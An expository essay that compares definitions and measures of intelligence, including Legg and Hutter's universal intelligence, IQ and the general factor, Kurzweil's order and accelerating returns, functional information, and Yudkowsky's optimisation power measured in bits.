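# Definitions of intelligence and optimisation power as measures of machine capability

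## What must be settled before machine and human intelligence can be compared?

Intelligence, in ordinary speech, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have long tried to produce it in machines. Comparing the intelligence of machines and people requires a definition that applies to both, and researchers have never agreed on one. Some define intelligence by success in reaching goals, others by speed of learning, by prediction, or by the creation of order that serves a purpose. Each definition leads to a different measure, and a machine may score higher than people on one and lower on another.

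### Some seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy varied definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". N. E. Haggerty listed faculties, from sensation and memory to reasoning, without mentioning a goal. Many of the definitions nevertheless treat intelligence as a property of an agent (anything that perceives and acts) dealing with an environment. They relate it to the agent's success at some goal and to how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these features into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

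That sentence sums up much of the collection, but the collection does not prove it right. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they argue for their own definition at length, they start from ten definitions of human intelligence that they chose because these take a similar view.

The remaining disputes concern substance as well as wording. Whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long an agent gets to learn before it is scored, since the child learns quickly but the adult can do more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter reject counting efficiency as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent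 than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They also hold that only results count, even if a machine gets them from a gigantic look-up table of stored answers. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions of this sort leave out how an agent acquires and uses its ability. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) compares definitions by Plato, Kant and three later thinkers, finds only partial overlap, and calls the whole question unresolved.

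### Definition, measure and test

A definition of intelligence states what it is, a measure assigns a number to how much of it a system has, and a test estimates that number. Physical strength, for example, might be defined as the ability to exert force, measured as the heaviest weight in kilograms that a person can lift, and tested with three attempts at lifting a barbell. Someone who slips on all three attempts will do badly on the test even though they are no weaker.

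The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter explain the danger of this definition with a case from mathematics. A random sequence is, roughly, one with no regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run a battery of tests. But if passing these tests were the definition of randomness, anybody could construct a sequence that followed a strict pattern but counted as random because it passed them all. Likewise, a machine with nothing but special routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies could earn a respectable score on an intelligence test and be next to useless at anything else, a possibility examiners can safely ignore when the candidate is human.

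Keeping the definition pure may produce a measure that can't be calculated. For example, no computer can exactly calculate universal intelligence, the measure Legg and Hutter built on their definition.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to define thinking and proposed an imitation game instead. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would err as often if a machine took the man's place. The game tests for resemblance to people, so it cannot show that a machine is better than they are.

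### What kind of number

For seven years in the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members ended about as divided as they began. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measurement comes in several kinds. What separates them is how far one can change the numbers without losing information. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, the kinds are these:

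| Scale | What the numbers tell | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also how differences compare | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | Also how many times greater | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, Kelvin temperature |

*Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 140 and 86, so the first number is no longer twice the second. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is the lowest possible temperature, the hotter object is about 10 percent hotter.

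"Twice as intelligent" has meaning only on a ratio scale, where zero stands for no intelligence and the units stay the same size throughout. Stevens placed intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that are meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. So an IQ of 140 does not mean that a person is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

Counting the puzzles solved in an hour gives a ratio scale for puzzles solved, but not necessarily for intelligence. We would need a separate argument to show that solving twice as many puzzles means having twice the intelligence. Some statisticians dislike classifying scales as nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio at all. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using this classification as a guide in designing statistical software. Their objection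 does not affect the point about ratios, which depends only on the fact that moving the zero point changes them.

### IQ and the general factor

The French psychologist Alfred Binet made the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as comparing weights and counting coins, and he scored each child against others of the same age. William Stern later turned such results into an intelligence quotient (IQ), which was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had a mental age of twelve and an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age. They now fit the raw scores of a large sample to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 130 means scoring higher than about 98 percent of the sample.

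These scores are stable and predict school results well, so they measure something, usually thought to be the general factor, *g*. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. In his data French and mathematics correlated at 0.67, and classics and music at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The factor *g* is a statistical summary of such correlations, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, two different sets of tests yield *g* factors that rank people in much the same way, but the cause of the correlations is still unknown. Spearman inferred a single underlying ability. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that many small independent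 abilities could produce the same pattern if each test drew on a different mix of them. On either account, *g* describes differences among people, so it cannot be derived from the scores of a single test-taker.

IQ is a rank within a human population, and it has no natural extension to machines. If the sample behind the bell curve included a million copies of one program, every human's IQ would shift, even though nobody's intelligence had changed. Legg and Hutter add that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the spread of machine performance changes with every advance in technology, so the reference group would keep changing. An IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion on the bell curve, so the current population of some eight billion is too small to contain that rank.

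One could instead keep machines out of the sample and read their scores off the human norms. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may return a value, but there is no pulse. Their argument rests on the standard model behind such tests, in which the score on question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. Test designers estimate these values from human answers. A language model might answer the same questions by drawing on something other than ξ. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) names an obvious candidate, memory of similar tests in the training data. The calculation would then still produce a score, but the score would not measure ξ. Before comparing two groups,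 one should therefore check for measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each score regardless of group.

The worked case in *Position* is a personality questionnaire, so it shows how the transfer can fail but does not prove that it fails for every reasoning test. It gives good reason to distrust a claim like "this model has an IQ of 130", but no reason to ignore that the model solved the problems. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing performance can be informative about what models can do.

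### Five terms

If neither IQ nor *g* can be applied to machines, a common measure needs a more general basis. The proposals use a few terms from information theory, decision theory and computer science, which can be illustrated with a driver and a car park that has eight bays in a row.

A *preference ordering* ranks possible outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better each one is. For example, the driver prefers a bay nearer the door to one further away. A *utility function* assigns numbers to the outcomes so that the sizes of the differences matter too, such as the seconds of walking that each bay saves. In Stevens's terms, the ordering is an ordinal scale and the utility function is at least an interval scale.

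A *baseline distribution* is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have if the system under study did nothing or acted at random. If a driver picks blindly among eight parking bays, each bay has a probability of 1/8. The *bit* is the unit of information, and an outcome of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. An outcome of probability 1/2 carries one bit, and landing in the bay by the door through blind choice carries three.

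*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length, also in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where *U* is the reference machine and *p* a program for it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can loop and print them. A trillion coin tosses will almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. A different reference machine gives different values, but only up to a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. For long strings that hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything else.

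### Can, will, and ever faster

Arguments about superhuman machines tend to treat three claims as one: that machines can exceed people on a given measure, that they will do so, and that they will then improve ever faster.

Machines can exceed people on a measure only if it has room above the human level and nothing prevents a machine from getting there. Computers already easily exceed people on narrow measures such as mental arithmetic and memory for digits, which people once considered hallmarks of human intelligence. The claim that machines can exceed people requires more support when the measure is broader.

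The claim that machines *will* exceed people in intelligence is a forecast. It depends on money, research, law and what people decide to build, and definitions of intelligence contain no facts about these. Someone could accept a proof that superhuman machines are possible and still doubt that anybody will make one.

In an intelligence explosion, machines would improve machine intelligence ever faster, because each improvement would speed up the next. The claim that this will happen needs evidence about how each improvement affects the next, and it is meaningful only on a scale whose units have been shown to be equal. Suppose machines built a year apart score 1, 2, 4 and 8. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, which looks explosive. But if the scale is only ordinal, the scores can equally well be replaced by their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which show steady improvement.

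### What to ask of a definition

Legg and Hutter judged tests and definitions of intelligence against twelve criteria, including generality, formal precision and freedom from cultural bias. For comparing machines with people, most of these criteria reduce to three questions.

1. What does the definition leave to the choice of whoever measures? Even a plain average hides choices. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Take a model that gets 90 percent of the law questions right and 50 percent of the chemistry, and another with those results reversed. Pool the questions and they score 84 and 56 percent. Weight the subjects equally and both score 70.

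2. Does it apply to people and machines alike? It is not enough that both can sit the same test. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an examiner who relied on sight would underrate them, and machines differ from people in their senses, speed and memory by more than rats do.

3. What does a higher score imply? Among people a higher IQ goes with better school results, which is much of the reason for caring about it. A higher score at chess may imply nothing beyond chess. Change the rules of the game, Legg and Hutter remark, and the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess, would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

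## Is intelligence the making of order that serves a purpose?

An examiner can compare people with machines by what they make as well as by how they answer questions. A wing, a watch and a computer program each do a job that almost no other arrangement of the same parts would do. Kurzweil calls this kind of fitness for a purpose "order" and bases his account of evolution, technology and thinking machines on it. His argument that machines will overtake people starts from the claim that order grows ever faster.

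### From noise to order

Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, reaches his definition by ruling out simpler ones, including the idea that order is the opposite of randomness. Noise, such as the hiss of an untuned radio, is random, and Kurzweil holds that it carries no information even though nobody can predict it. The pattern 010101... is as far from random as possible, but its regularity is not enough to make it order. After the first couple of digits it also carries no information, because anyone can predict the rest.

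Kurzweil uses "information" to mean data that is as unpredictable as noise but has a meaning in some process, like the DNA code of an organism or the bits of a program. This differs from the standard usage in information theory, where a trillion coin tosses carry a trillion bits whether or not they mean anything.

Kurzweil defines order as "information that fits a purpose," and the better the fit, the greater the order. A recording of radiation levels from space is information, but it fits no purpose, so doubling its length does not produce a deeper order. For living things the purpose is survival, and for an evolutionary algorithm (a program that solves a problem by simulating evolution) set to invest in shares, it is making money.

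He separates order from complexity because simplifying something sometimes makes it fit its purpose better. A short trading program that earns more than a long one has more order and less data. A scientific theory that unites several older ones reduces complexity and may well increase order. He thinks evolution tends to increase both complexity and order, but only as a general trend.

He defines intelligence separately, as the best use of limited resources to reach goals. A product's order therefore doesn't show how intelligently it was produced. Evolution took billions of years to make the human brain. An engineer who reached an equally good design in a decade would have created just as much order with far more intelligence. So even with a perfect measure of order, measuring intelligence would also require counting the time and other resources used.

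Kurzweil gives no unit for order and leaves the purpose to whoever defines the problem. Suppose one trading program turns $100 into $110 and another turns it into $120. The second fits its purpose better, but it could have twice the order (judging by profit) or 9 percent more (judging by the final sum), and the definition gives no way to choose between these measures. Comparing either program with one that diagnoses illness is even harder because they share no purpose. In Stevens's terms, order can be measured on an ordinal scale at best, and only within a single purpose, so Kurzweil's further claim that it increases exponentially has no definite meaning.

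### A number for order

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure that goes some way to filling the gap. He was working on RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of building block called nucleotides. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* recounts, Szostak pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity neglects what a molecule does. A random-looking strand has high complexity even if it is useless. His alternative, functional information, depends on how rare it is for a strand to do a given job. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, a paper that Szostak co-wrote, extended the measure to other systems:

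I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here *x* is the function, Eₓ is a level of performance at it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well.

Take RNA strands ten nucleotides long. There are 4¹⁰ of them, or 1,048,576, which equals 2²⁰. Suppose that 16 of these strands, or 2⁴, bind a target molecule strongly enough for some use. The fraction is 2⁴/2²⁰ = 1/65,536, so the functional information is 16 bits. Someone who drew strands blindly would need 65,536 draws on average to find one that works. If the required strength goes up until a single strand qualifies, the figure rises to 20 bits, the most that a strand of this length can have. If every strand qualifies, it is zero. (The same logarithm, applied to outcomes instead of configurations, gives Yudkowsky's optimisation power.)

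The formula matches Kurzweil's account in most of his cases. A typical random strand binds poorly and scores close to zero. Extra length adds nothing unless it improves performance, and a simple solution can outscore a complicated one. The formula differs from his account on regularity. A strand of ten identical nucleotides carries almost no information in his sense, but if it were one of the 16 that bind, it would have 16 bits like the others. The formula's result seems better, since a repetitive molecule that binds is no less fit for its purpose.

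Someone still has to choose the purpose, since an enzyme can have much functional information for one chemical reaction and none for most others. The amount also depends on the enzyme's surroundings. According to *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021), the functional information of HIV protease, an enzyme of the AIDS virus, falls when patients receive antiviral drugs and rises again as the virus becomes resistant.

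Functional information also doesn't measure how much effort it took to find a solution. A chemist who designs a working strand in five attempts and a robot that tries 65,000 at random end up with the same 16 bits. By Kurzweil's definition, the chemist is much more intelligent than the robot.

### Letters, programs and molecules

Hazen and colleagues tried the formula on three kinds of system. The first was ten-letter messages reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably bring the fire brigade, and so might versions with spelling mistakes. They guessed, for illustration, that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴) possible strings would work, which gives about 37 bits out of a maximum of 47. A longer message is not always better, because any message that starts with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should bring the fire brigade whatever letters follow.

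Hazen and colleagues next used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. For these measurements they typically generated ten million programs at random, without letting them evolve, and counted how often each one carried out a task such as addition. Among programs with on the order of a hundred instructions, about one in a thousand could do at least one logical or arithmetic task, so even that modest ability corresponds to about 10 bits.

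When they plotted functional information against performance, the curve had gaps. In programs of 300 instructions, one gap always fell between 48 and 49 executions of the logical operation NAND, and another between 58 and 59. They attribute the gaps to several unrelated families of solutions, each with its own maximum performance. Once the required performance exceeds a family's maximum, none of its programs qualify, and the fraction of successful programs falls abruptly. For comparison, they counted the 1s in random strings of 100 digits, and that curve was smooth.

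The Avida work also shows two practical limits. A sample of ten million programs cannot reveal anything much rarer than one in ten million, or about 23 bits, while the theoretical maximum for 300 instructions is about 1,410 bits. Working programs are also rarer among short strings than among long ones, so a short program gets more bits than a long one for the same performance. This second limit complicates comparisons between people and machines, because brains and computers have different sets of possible configurations, so equal numbers of bits would not mean equal ability.

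Hazen and colleagues used earlier measurements of RNA strands that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. Strands that bound ten times as strongly were about a thousand times rarer, a difference of roughly 10 bits. Each bit of functional information represents an equal step in rarity, but how much performance improves with each bit has to be measured separately.

A full count is not feasible for most systems. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* mentions experiments that start with as many as 10¹⁶ random RNA strands, but there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible strands of 100 nucleotides. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) gives 1.34 bits for the strand that a simulated protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, needs to be viable. This means that about 40 percent of the candidates would work.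 But because the full set is too large to search, the candidates were only the 160 strands for which simulations existed, and a different 160 could have given a different figure.

### A proposed law of increase

Szostak's laboratory method shows how functional information can rise. He isolated the RNA strands that bound a target, mutated them slightly, selected the best binders and repeated the process. With each round, the functional information of the selected strands moved closer to the theoretical maximum. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that something similar happens throughout nature. Under its proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions.

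Wong and colleagues apply this idea well outside biology. The first stars consisted mostly of hydrogen and helium, and stellar processes have since produced more than a hundred elements. About twenty minerals condensed around ageing stars, while Earth now has more than 5,900. Stars and minerals pursue no goals, so "function" here has to mean something weaker than purpose, and Wong and colleagues start from persistence. Some things, such as hard minerals, persist because they are stable, while others, such as hurricanes and organisms, persist by keeping a process going. They also propose that there is selection for novelty, the capacity to keep generating new functions.

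Functional information can rise because the required performance rises or because the number of possible configurations grows. In the RNA example, suppose that longer strands or new building blocks double the number of possible strands without adding any that bind. The 16 successful strands now have 17 bits each, although none binds better than before. The law therefore doesn't necessarily describe growing ability.

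Critics told Quanta Magazine that the quantity changes with context and that nobody can calculate it, which makes the law untestable. Wong and colleagues reply to the first objection that one can specify the function and the environment objectively, so the quantity can depend on context without being subjective. They are right once somebody has fixed the function, but for a general ability like intelligence, choosing the function is most of the problem.

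Hazen and his colleagues largely concede the objection about calculation. They write in their paper that the analysis is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems, and Hazen accepts that nobody can calculate the figure even for a single living cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions are also beyond calculation but which engineers understand well enough to steer spacecraft through. This comparison makes functional information seem easier to estimate than it is. Astronomers know the law of gravity and can estimate the error in their approximations, but a biologist who knows one enzyme that works usually has no idea how many unknown molecules would work as well, and the measure depends on that count.

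Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University with a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine there is "no way to test it objectively" and asked what an experiment would look for. Wong and Hazen point to further work on minerals, on the formation of elements and on artificial life. Wong also suggests looking for signs of selection in the chemistry of other planets. These are research plans so far. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, a letter answering another critic, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues maintain that simple things can stay common while complexity increases, and that the law does not put humans at the centre.

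Part of the law is close to true by definition, because a process that keeps the best performers and discards the rest will leave better performers than it started with. The evidence is thin for the bolder claim that one law covers stars, minerals and organisms. Hazen and Wong expanded the argument into a book, *Time's Second Arrow*, in February 2026. A review at Integral World calls the proposition exciting but in need of much more scrutiny.

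Even if the law is correct, we can learn little from it about when machines might surpass people. Engineers select among many designs, so its conditions probably hold for technology. But it includes no rate of increase, and Wong and colleagues say that evolution need not be continuous or permanent. If a planet freezes, for instance, its minerals almost stop evolving.

### From order to computing power

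Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a much stronger claim. His argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is roughly as follows.

1. Evolution uses the products of one stage to create the next. DNA kept a record of successful designs, which made further evolution faster, and engineers now design computers on computers.
2. Order therefore builds on itself and increases exponentially.
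3. A "correlate" is that the returns of the process, such as its speed, power or cost-effectiveness, also increase exponentially.
4. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
5. Any particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over.

Ray Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, traces increasing order from atoms through DNA, brains and machines to a merger of human and machine intelligence.

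The best evidence concerns step 3. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and about every year by 2000. The trend continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it did not depend on any one of them.

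A mathematical supplement to the essay explains this growth with three quantities. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* is spending on computation. The simpler version leaves out spending:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is the equation for compound interest, so both quantities grow exponentially.

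Kurzweil then lets spending grow exponentially as well, with knowledge accumulating in proportion to N × V. The percentage growth rate of *W* now rises exponentially, so *W* grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential. His printed solution, V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a × b^(cdt²), which grows more slowly than a true double exponential because its exponent grows only as t². His conclusion still holds, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.

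The assumptions are the weak point. Kurzweil calls V = C₁W conservative because he thinks innovations multiply each other's effects. But if ideas get harder to find and computing power grows only with the square root of knowledge, then under constant spending knowledge grows as t² and computing power grows linearly. This small change to the first equation is enough to stop computing power from accelerating. Spending on computers, *N*, also cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

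None of the three quantities is order. The word "correlate" in step 3 marks a shift from the claim that order increases exponentially to the claim that speed and cost-effectiveness do. All of Kurzweil's measurements concern the second claim. He has data on calculations per second per $1,000 but none on how well information fits a purpose, which he could not measure because he never gave order a unit.

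His own example of the radiation recording counts against substituting calculation speed for order. More calculations per second need not produce a deeper order, just as more data does not in the recording. For example, running a bad trading program on a faster computer makes it lose money sooner and does not improve its trades.

Under his definition of intelligence, whether cheaper computation makes a machine more intelligent depends on which resource is limited. If money is the limited resource, cheaper computation lets a machine achieve more with what it has. But if computation is the limited resource, a machine that needs a thousand times as many calculations to reach the same goal has made worse use of it, however cheap each calculation is.

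Kurzweil distinguishes computing power from intelligence, and calls hardware of human capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expects the software to come mainly from copying the brain, which he thinks microscopic robots will scan from inside by 2030. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) whether enthusiasm about hardware was hiding a lack of real improvement in software.

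Kurzweil also argues that once a machine reaches the human level it will "necessarily soar past it". Machines can copy a skill to each other in seconds, whereas each person has to learn a skill such as French from scratch. Electronic circuits are also far faster than neurons, and machine memory is more reliable. These advantages are a better argument for machines overtaking people than anything about order. But the argument only applies to a machine that has already reached the human level, and the trend in computing power does not show that any machine will.

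### The symposium's objections

In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, several speakers put objections to Kurzweil directly. The critic Edward Rothstein thought the idea of a link between order, chaos and technological change was important, provided somebody could formalise it. But he suspected the brain was many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed.

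Kurzweil answered that underestimating the brain's capacity would hardly matter. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, his forecasts would be nine years late. A factor of a million would make them seventeen years late, and a factor of a billion twenty-six. The arithmetic is correct for something that doubles every ten or eleven months. But Kurzweil also assumes that the doubling would continue for another quarter of a century, and that the brain's intricacy is a matter of how many calculations it performs. If the difficulty lies in how the brain is organised, no amount of computing power would make up for not knowing that organisation.

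Kurzweil (2020) has a separate answer to the worry about organisation, in essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because the brain grows from a genome that compresses to only 23 million bytes, which is smaller than many commercial programs. The figure is a good reason to think that brains are not infinitely complex. But like a Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the machine that runs the program. The genome leaves out most of what turns it into a mind, because it needs a living cell inside a mother's body to run it and, as Kurzweil himself adds, the brain then organises itself through contact with the world.

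Rothstein also asked why exponential growth should not reach a limit, as it does when rabbits run out of food. Kurzweil replied that the growth of technology uses two resources: the order already created, which supplies the tools for the next stage, and the chaos of the surrounding world, which supplies new options. He said neither would run out for centuries. He admitted in the same answer that order is "not necessarily trivial to define". Even if he is right about both resources, the industry also needs electricity, factories and trained engineers, and shortages of these can stop growth much sooner.

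Partisan Review reports that another speaker, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, argued that the brain is so complex that nobody could be sure of having all the data needed to copy it. Meteorologists still could not make reliable long-term forecasts, even though the weather seems simpler than the brain. Kurzweil's reply dealt mostly with entropy and did not answer the point about the brain's complexity. He said that simulated evolution on a computer speeds up and then levels off because the simulation contains only limited chaos, whereas evolution in the open world has far more to draw on.

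Stent's objection has lost much of its force since then because no one had to scan a brain to build today's leading AI systems. They got their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text and other data. Stent may still have been right about copying brains.

The social scientist Guy Burgess questioned whether people would let the forecasts come true. He observed that when investors see a forecast of losses, they change what they do and the forecast fails. According to Partisan Review, he suggested that thinking machines "might well go the way of nuclear power" if people dislike where they lead. Kurzweil's equations don't account for this. In them, spending on computers simply grows, but that spending depends on decisions that governments, companies and voters can reverse.

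### The forecasts so far

Rothstein said at the symposium that almost all past predictions about technology had been wrong, though he denied that this refuted Kurzweil's. Some of the dates Kurzweil gave have now passed, so those predictions can be judged individually.

His forecasts were most accurate for large machines. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match that by 2010. The fastest supercomputer of 2010, Tianhe-1A in China, reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. Its successor, Tianhe-2, exceeded 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013, three years later than he had forecast.

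Kurzweil also expected the same capacity to cost $1,000 by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022, cost $1,599, which is close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second, or about 1/240 of the capacity he predicted. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic that is good enough for many neural networks narrows the gap to a factor of perhaps ten to thirty. At the rate of improvement Kurzweil expected, a 240-fold gap would take about seven years to close, but it would take sixteen if price-performance doubles only every two years.

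Highly capable AI arrived without a $1,000 computer that could match the human brain's processing power. Companies trained their systems on many thousands of expensive chips at once, so total spending mattered at least as much as the price of a calculation. Kurzweil's second set of equations accounts for total spending, but his famous charts of computation per $1,000 do not.

His forecasts about everyday life were less accurate. He told the Partisan Review symposium that by 2009 computers would be hidden in glasses and clothing, and that everyone would be constantly connected to the Web. In 2009 constant connection was on its way, but people were still carrying visible devices, namely laptops and early smartphones. For 2019 he predicted virtual reality that fully engaged sight, hearing and touch. The headsets on sale that year handled sight and hearing reasonably well, but rarely simulated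 touch with anything more than a vibrating controller.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date that has not yet arrived. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a version of Turing's test by then. Machines already outperform most people at a wide range of written work, and the date looks far less far-fetched than it did in 2002. But Kurzweil's 2001 account of human-level intelligence was broader than that test. It included musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving about in the physical world, and responding appropriately to emotion. A machine could therefore win him the bet through conversation alone without being able to move about.

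## How is optimisation power counted in bits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring in bits how far a process pushes events towards the outcomes it prefers. Kurzweil had given no unit for order, a related quantity. Yudkowsky stated the idea in a blog post, *Optimization* (2008), and developed it weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure depends only on results, so the process can be a chess player, a company, natural selection or a machine.

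### From a ranking to a number

The procedure has four steps.

1. Rank all possible outcomes by the preferences of the process.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm.

Suppose the driver in the eight-bay car park gets the second-nearest bay to the door. Two of the eight bays, or 1/4, are at least as good, so the driver scores 2 bits. The nearest bay would score 3 bits, and the furthest would score zero because every bay is at least as good.

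Plain counting assumes that all outcomes are equally likely by default. If they are not, one adds up their probabilities under the baseline distribution *p*:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′), summed over every outcome x′ at least as good as x

The score therefore depends on both the driver and the baseline. If chance would do as well only once in a million tries, the result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so a blind guesser would need twice as many tries. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities quickly become tiny. For example, someone shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

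Bits measure how rare a result is, which can differ greatly from how much it matters. Correctly setting a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed counts for one bit if both positions are equally likely, while doing the same for a thousand unimportant switches counts for a thousand. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. In the long discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong, others replied that some problems leave little to gain. If half of all solutions are worth 99 percent of the maximum, one bit is enough to reach that level and a hundred more can add very little. That explains Armstrong's case, but it also means that nobody can judge how dangerous or useful a machine is from its bits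 alone.

### Outcomes, actions and plans

A driver who parks blindly and happens to land in the best bay scores 3 bits, the same as one who found it by skill. To reduce the effect of luck, one can score an action by the average of the bits it might achieve:

OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) × OP(x)

Here pₐ(x) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *x*. A routine that gets the best bay half the time and the second best the other half scores 2.5 bits. Parking at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, so chance alone scores above zero. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed averaging for much the same reason, and suggested keeping the word "power" for the average and calling the score of a single run "pressure exerted".

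Averaging bits can give a gamble the same score as a better certain outcome. A driver who is certain of the second-best bay scores 2 bits. So does a driver with an even chance of the best bay (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit). But if the four nearest bays save 60, 55, 50 and 10 seconds of walking, the certain option saves 55 seconds and the gamble saves only 35 on average. The scores miss this difference because a preference ordering doesn't include how much better one bay is than another.

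Yudkowsky's own method for uncertain outcomes ranks plans by their expected utility and calculates what fraction of all possible plans would do at least as well as the chosen one. This handles the gamble correctly, but the examiner has to estimate where each plan would lead. Yudkowsky warns that an examiner who knows less than the planner will underrate the planner. The main sign of this is that the plans keep turning out better than the examiner expected.

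### The same formula as functional information

Hazen and colleagues had published the same formula a year earlier as their measure of functional information. Replacing configurations with outcomes, and the function with a preference ordering, gives optimisation power. Functional information uses a number for performance only to decide which configurations qualify, so it too does not measure how much better one configuration is than another.

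The two measures differ in where the ranking comes from. In the earlier RNA example, a strand that binds its target has 16 bits of functional information for binding, whether or not anybody wanted it to bind. A chemist who tried to make a binding strand and succeeded also has 16 bits of optimisation power. But a chemist who wanted a non-binding strand and made this one by mistake has none, because every possible strand is at least as good for that purpose.

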